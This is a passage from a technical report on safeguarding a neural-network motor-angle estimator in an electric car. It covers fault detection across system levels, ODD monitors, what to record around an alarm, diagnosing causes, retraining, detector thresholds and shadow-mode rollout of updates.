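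The best response also depends on the situation. In an example from Nolte and colleagues, a car that cannot detect objects behind it can still cross a junction but should avoid braking hard, while a car that cannot detect objects to its left has to stop. A torque limit that hardly matters in slow traffic can be dangerous during overtaking. An ordinary car may not detect that it is overtaking, so its mode manager should warn the driver early.

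### One sensor fault across three levels

This example follows a fault through the invented car. The current sensor in phase $a$ is cool and reads correctly when the journey begins, but it heats up and develops an offset of 24 amperes while the car is travelling at 100 km/h. The network's 8° error is an assumption.

| Time | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 ms | Component | The OOD detector flags 20 of 100 samples, which exceeds its alarm limit of 15 |
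| 10 to 20 ms | Sub-system | The network and the observer disagree by 8°, and the phase currents add up to 24 amperes. The unit switches to the observer |
| By 100 ms | Sub-system | The unit reports a suspected current-sensor fault to the vehicle |
| By 200 ms | System | The ODD handler narrows the domain to 105 newton-metres and 70 km/h |
| Next 20 seconds | System | The mode manager warns the driver and gradually lowers both limits |
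| Next stop | Sub-system | With no current flowing, the sensors read 24, 0 and 0 amperes, which identifies phase $a$ |

The observer works well as a replacement under this particular fault. The offset shifts $i_\alpha$ by 16 amperes, which changes the calculated resistive voltage by only 0.16 volts. At 100 km/h the back-EMF is about 243 volts, so the observer's angle moves by less than 0.1° (own calculation).

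However, changing the estimator does not correct the current measurement. The current controllers still receive the wrong reading, and if they follow it fully, the torque pulsates by up to 7 newton-metres in either direction during each magnetic cycle. The controllers may also spread the error across the sensors. In the extreme case, all three sensors show the same average of 8 amperes, and the unit cannot identify the faulty one until no current flows (own calculations).

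Once the unit has identified the faulty sensor, it can calculate the current in phase $a$ from the other two. It can then no longer check the sum of the three currents, because the calculated value always makes the sum zero. The car should therefore keep its restrictions until a workshop replaces the sensor.

For up to 20 seconds, the car is outside its new restricted domain because it is still slowing down. The developers have to validate this transition too, including the observer's accuracy at 100 km/h. On a steep descent, reducing the motor's torque may not slow the car, so the mode manager would have to rely on the driver or the friction brakes.

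### A flight test of an ODD monitor

An aviation experiment gives measured evidence that operating limits can matter, although it did not involve motor control. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested a network for detecting people on an air taxi's landing site. They flew a drone over mannequins and set the network's ODD to altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10° of vertical. They deliberately broke these limits on several flights.

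| Images | Detections that were correct (precision) | Mannequins found (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| All test images | 74% | 51% |
| Only images within the ODD | 96% | 87% |

The test set contained 587 randomly selected images with 684 labelled objects. The size of the improvement depends on how many flights outside the limits the researchers included, so it does not predict the benefit in normal service. Even within the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, so checking operating conditions cannot replace checks on the network.

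On another flight, Torens and colleagues covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape to imitate a faulty sensor. The planned altitude, speed and camera angle were within the limits, and average brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of image complexity) barely changed. But the amount of visible edges was at most 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in the other images. A car's ODD monitor would miss a drifting current sensor in the same way.

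### Duties after release

Scholz and colleagues write that ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 emphasise monitoring an AI component's performance after release and managing shifts in its data. For the reassessment after every update, developers need a record linking each safety assumption to the design decisions and tests behind it.

This requires a plan before the first alarm. Hodge and colleagues call for an update strategy that defines the immediate reaction to an alert, how to assess its impact and how to correct the cause. For a fleet of cars, the plan should also say who may reduce a limit remotely and how quickly. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), which concerns automated vehicles, separates monitoring (collecting data to test the assumptions in the safety case), response (taking remedial action) and change (proposals to improve or extend the vehicle's capabilities).

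### What to record around an alarm

Torens and colleagues report that, under European aviation guidance, developers should provide a way to record the data needed to explain an AI system's behaviour afterwards. Engineers need two kinds of recording for the motor because the signals change at very different rates.

The fast recording should contain the three phase currents, the two voltages that enter the network, the supply voltage, the sine and cosine estimates, the observer's angle and the detector's score. At 10 kHz and two bytes per value, recording these ten signals from 0.2 seconds before the alarm to 0.1 seconds after it takes 60 KB. The slow recording should contain the winding temperature, wheel speed, torque command, supply voltage, active estimator and active limits. Ten minutes of these six signals at ten samples a second take another 72 KB (own calculations). The file also needs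 the software version, the thresholds and the time since the last sensor check.

The car should save short recordings at random times as well as recording alarms. Alarm records alone would be misleading, because a missed error raises no alarm. Engineers can use the random recordings to learn what normal driving looks like and to search for missed errors.

Field recordings lack the true rotor angle, so engineers cannot use them directly as training data. The observer's angle cannot replace the true angle because the network and the observer can share an error. Engineers have to measure the true angle by reproducing the recorded speed, torque, temperature and supply voltage on a test bench with an encoder.

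### Finding the cause

Hodge and colleagues attribute shifts in a network's input data to system faults, changed surroundings and biased sampling during development. A drifting current sensor is a system fault, and a temperature range missing from the development data is a sampling problem. Motor ageing goes beyond the shifts they describe because it can change which angle corresponds to the same currents and voltages.

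None of these three causes has a unique alarm pattern, so engineers have to compare several clues. The table is this report's own proposal, based on the motor equations.

| Clue | Faulty sensor | Ageing motor | Gap in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current readings with no current flowing | Often show an offset | Normal | Normal |
| Sum of the phase currents | Often too large | Normal | Normal |
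| Start of the problem | Sudden or gradual | Gradual, over months or years | From the first day, whenever the condition occurs |
| Affected cars | Usually individual cars | Mostly older or heavily used cars | Most cars under the same condition |
| After replacing the sensor | Error disappears | Error remains | Error remains |
| New motor on a test bench | Works correctly | Works correctly | Shows the same error |

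A test while the car is coasting can help separate weak magnets from faulty current sensors. If the controller keeps the motor current at zero at moderate speed, the voltage is almost entirely back-EMF, and a sensor gain error has no effect. If the magnets have weakened by 5%, the back-EMF at 5000 rpm falls from 147 to 139 volts (own calculation). Engineers have to compare readings at similar magnet temperatures, because typical neodymium magnets temporarily lose about 0.1% of their strength per degree of warming, so a magnet that is 50 degrees hotter would look much like one that has permanently lost 5%.

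The causes can also combine. Current sensors may drift in many cars as the cars age, which would look like motor ageing in the fleet statistics. Engineers should replace the sensors in some of these cars before they conclude that the motors have aged.

### When to retrain

A single broken sensor should be repaired. Retraining makes sense if tests with an encoder show that the network returns wrong angles in a condition that the ODD permits. If the problem is ageing, the developers need recordings of motors from heavily used cars, or of motors they have aged artificially.

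If the angle is right but the detector keeps raising alarms, the detector needs better data and the network can stay unchanged. Engineers must confirm the angle first, because if the software automatically added the data behind every frequent alarm to the detector's normal data, the detector would learn to accept a common sensor fault.

Until an update is ready, the carmaker can narrow the ODD, for example by reducing torque when the winding exceeds 120 °C.

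### Why an update needs new tests and detectors

A retrained network can improve on hot motors but get worse on cold ones, or become more sensitive to a voltage offset. Developers therefore have to repeat the robustness tests over the whole permitted range and compare the results for each condition separately. They also have to repeat the conversion tests with the new weights.

The detector has to change along with the training data. A detector trained on cool motors would keep flagging hot ones even if the new network handles them well. But a detector trained on the wider data can miss faults that the old one caught.

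In an invented example, a detector monitors one voltage error, which has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 volt in the old training data. A sensor fault of 4 volts has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 16, above the threshold of 9. If adding data from hot motors doubles the standard deviation to 2 volts, the same fault has a squared distance of only 4 and goes undetected. Lowering the threshold to catch it would flag about 5% of normal samples, assuming a bell-shaped distribution (own calculations). Including the winding temperature in the detector could avoid this trade-off between missed faults and false alarms.

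Widening the ODD requires new tests even if the network stays the same. If the invented car's top speed rises from 160 to 180 km/h, the angle error caused by a 9 µs delay grows from 2.9° to 3.2°, which exceeds the tolerance. The rectified back-EMF with open phases also rises, from about 675 to 760 volts (own calculations). The developers would have to check the inverter's protection as well as the network, the detector and its threshold.

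### Running an update without letting it act

Before a new network controls the motor, the carmaker can run it in shadow mode, where it receives the same inputs as the old network but its outputs are only recorded. *MANNHEIM*, the final report of a German research project (Klöss, Bohara and colleagues, 2025), includes this method in a seven-phase cycle of planning, creating, verifying, packaging, configuring, releasing and monitoring software. It also describes tools for tracking data drift. It reports that four industrial use cases demonstrated the overall approach, but none of them tested a motor's position estimate.

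Shadow mode is especially useful for measuring false alarms because a fleet quickly collects the many hours of driving this requires. If 10,000 cars each drive an hour a day, they collect 300,000 hours in a month. A month without alarms would show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below one per 100,000 hours, provided the cars cover the relevant conditions (own calculation, assuming independent alarms).

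Measuring the network's accuracy is harder. The recorder can show where the old and new networks disagree, but engineers need a test bench with an encoder to tell which is right.

In shadow mode, the old network still controls the motor, so an update can look stable there and become unstable once it takes control. Developers should run the update in closed loop on a test bench first, then in a few monitored test vehicles, and keep the previous version available in case they have to withdraw the update. ISO/TR 4804 includes change management and regression prevention (checking that an update does not break something that worked before) among its topics for field operation.

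### Whether the ODD evolves with use

Carmakers learn about new conditions from driving and may have to revise the limits. But frequent use does not make a condition safe, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge for ODDs derived from data. The requirement in Scholz and colleagues' white paper to reassess safety assumptions after each update is a better guide than their description of the ODD as "a safety envelope that evolves with every mile and every edge case".

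Widening the limits requires more evidence than narrowing them. The earlier consistency test requires that every condition in the ODD $C$ lead only to inputs that the network must handle. The test still holds if the carmaker removes conditions from $C$, but has to be shown to hold for any condition it adds. A carmaker can therefore reduce a torque limit quickly as a safety measure, but should raise it only after new validation. Restoring the original limits after a repair does not require new validation, because the developers have already validated them for a working car.

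Even narrowing the network's operating limits can cause problems. If the carmaker raises the network's minimum speed from 1000 to 2000 rpm, the low-speed estimator has to cover the range between 12 and 24 km/h, and the carmaker needs evidence that it works there.

A server can distribute new limits, but the car must be able to enforce them without a connection. For automated driving, the NDS Association, which publishes a specification for navigation data, similarly proposes managing the ODD on a server and evaluating it in the vehicle. If the connection is lost, the last valid limits for the motor should stay in force. The car should accept wider limits only together with the software version for which the developers validated them.

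In work on remotely driven cars, Brettin and colleagues describe how to widen a domain step by step. Before adding a new region, the operator analyses its roads and speed limits, predicts how often the connection will fail there, and validates the connection, the vehicle system and the remote driver. If monitoring later detects a change, the vehicle enters a minimal risk state until the operator has evaluated the change. A carmaker that wants to raise the motor's temperature limit could similarly test hot motors on a bench, retrain and retest the network and its monitors, run them in shadow mode, and only then release the higher limit.
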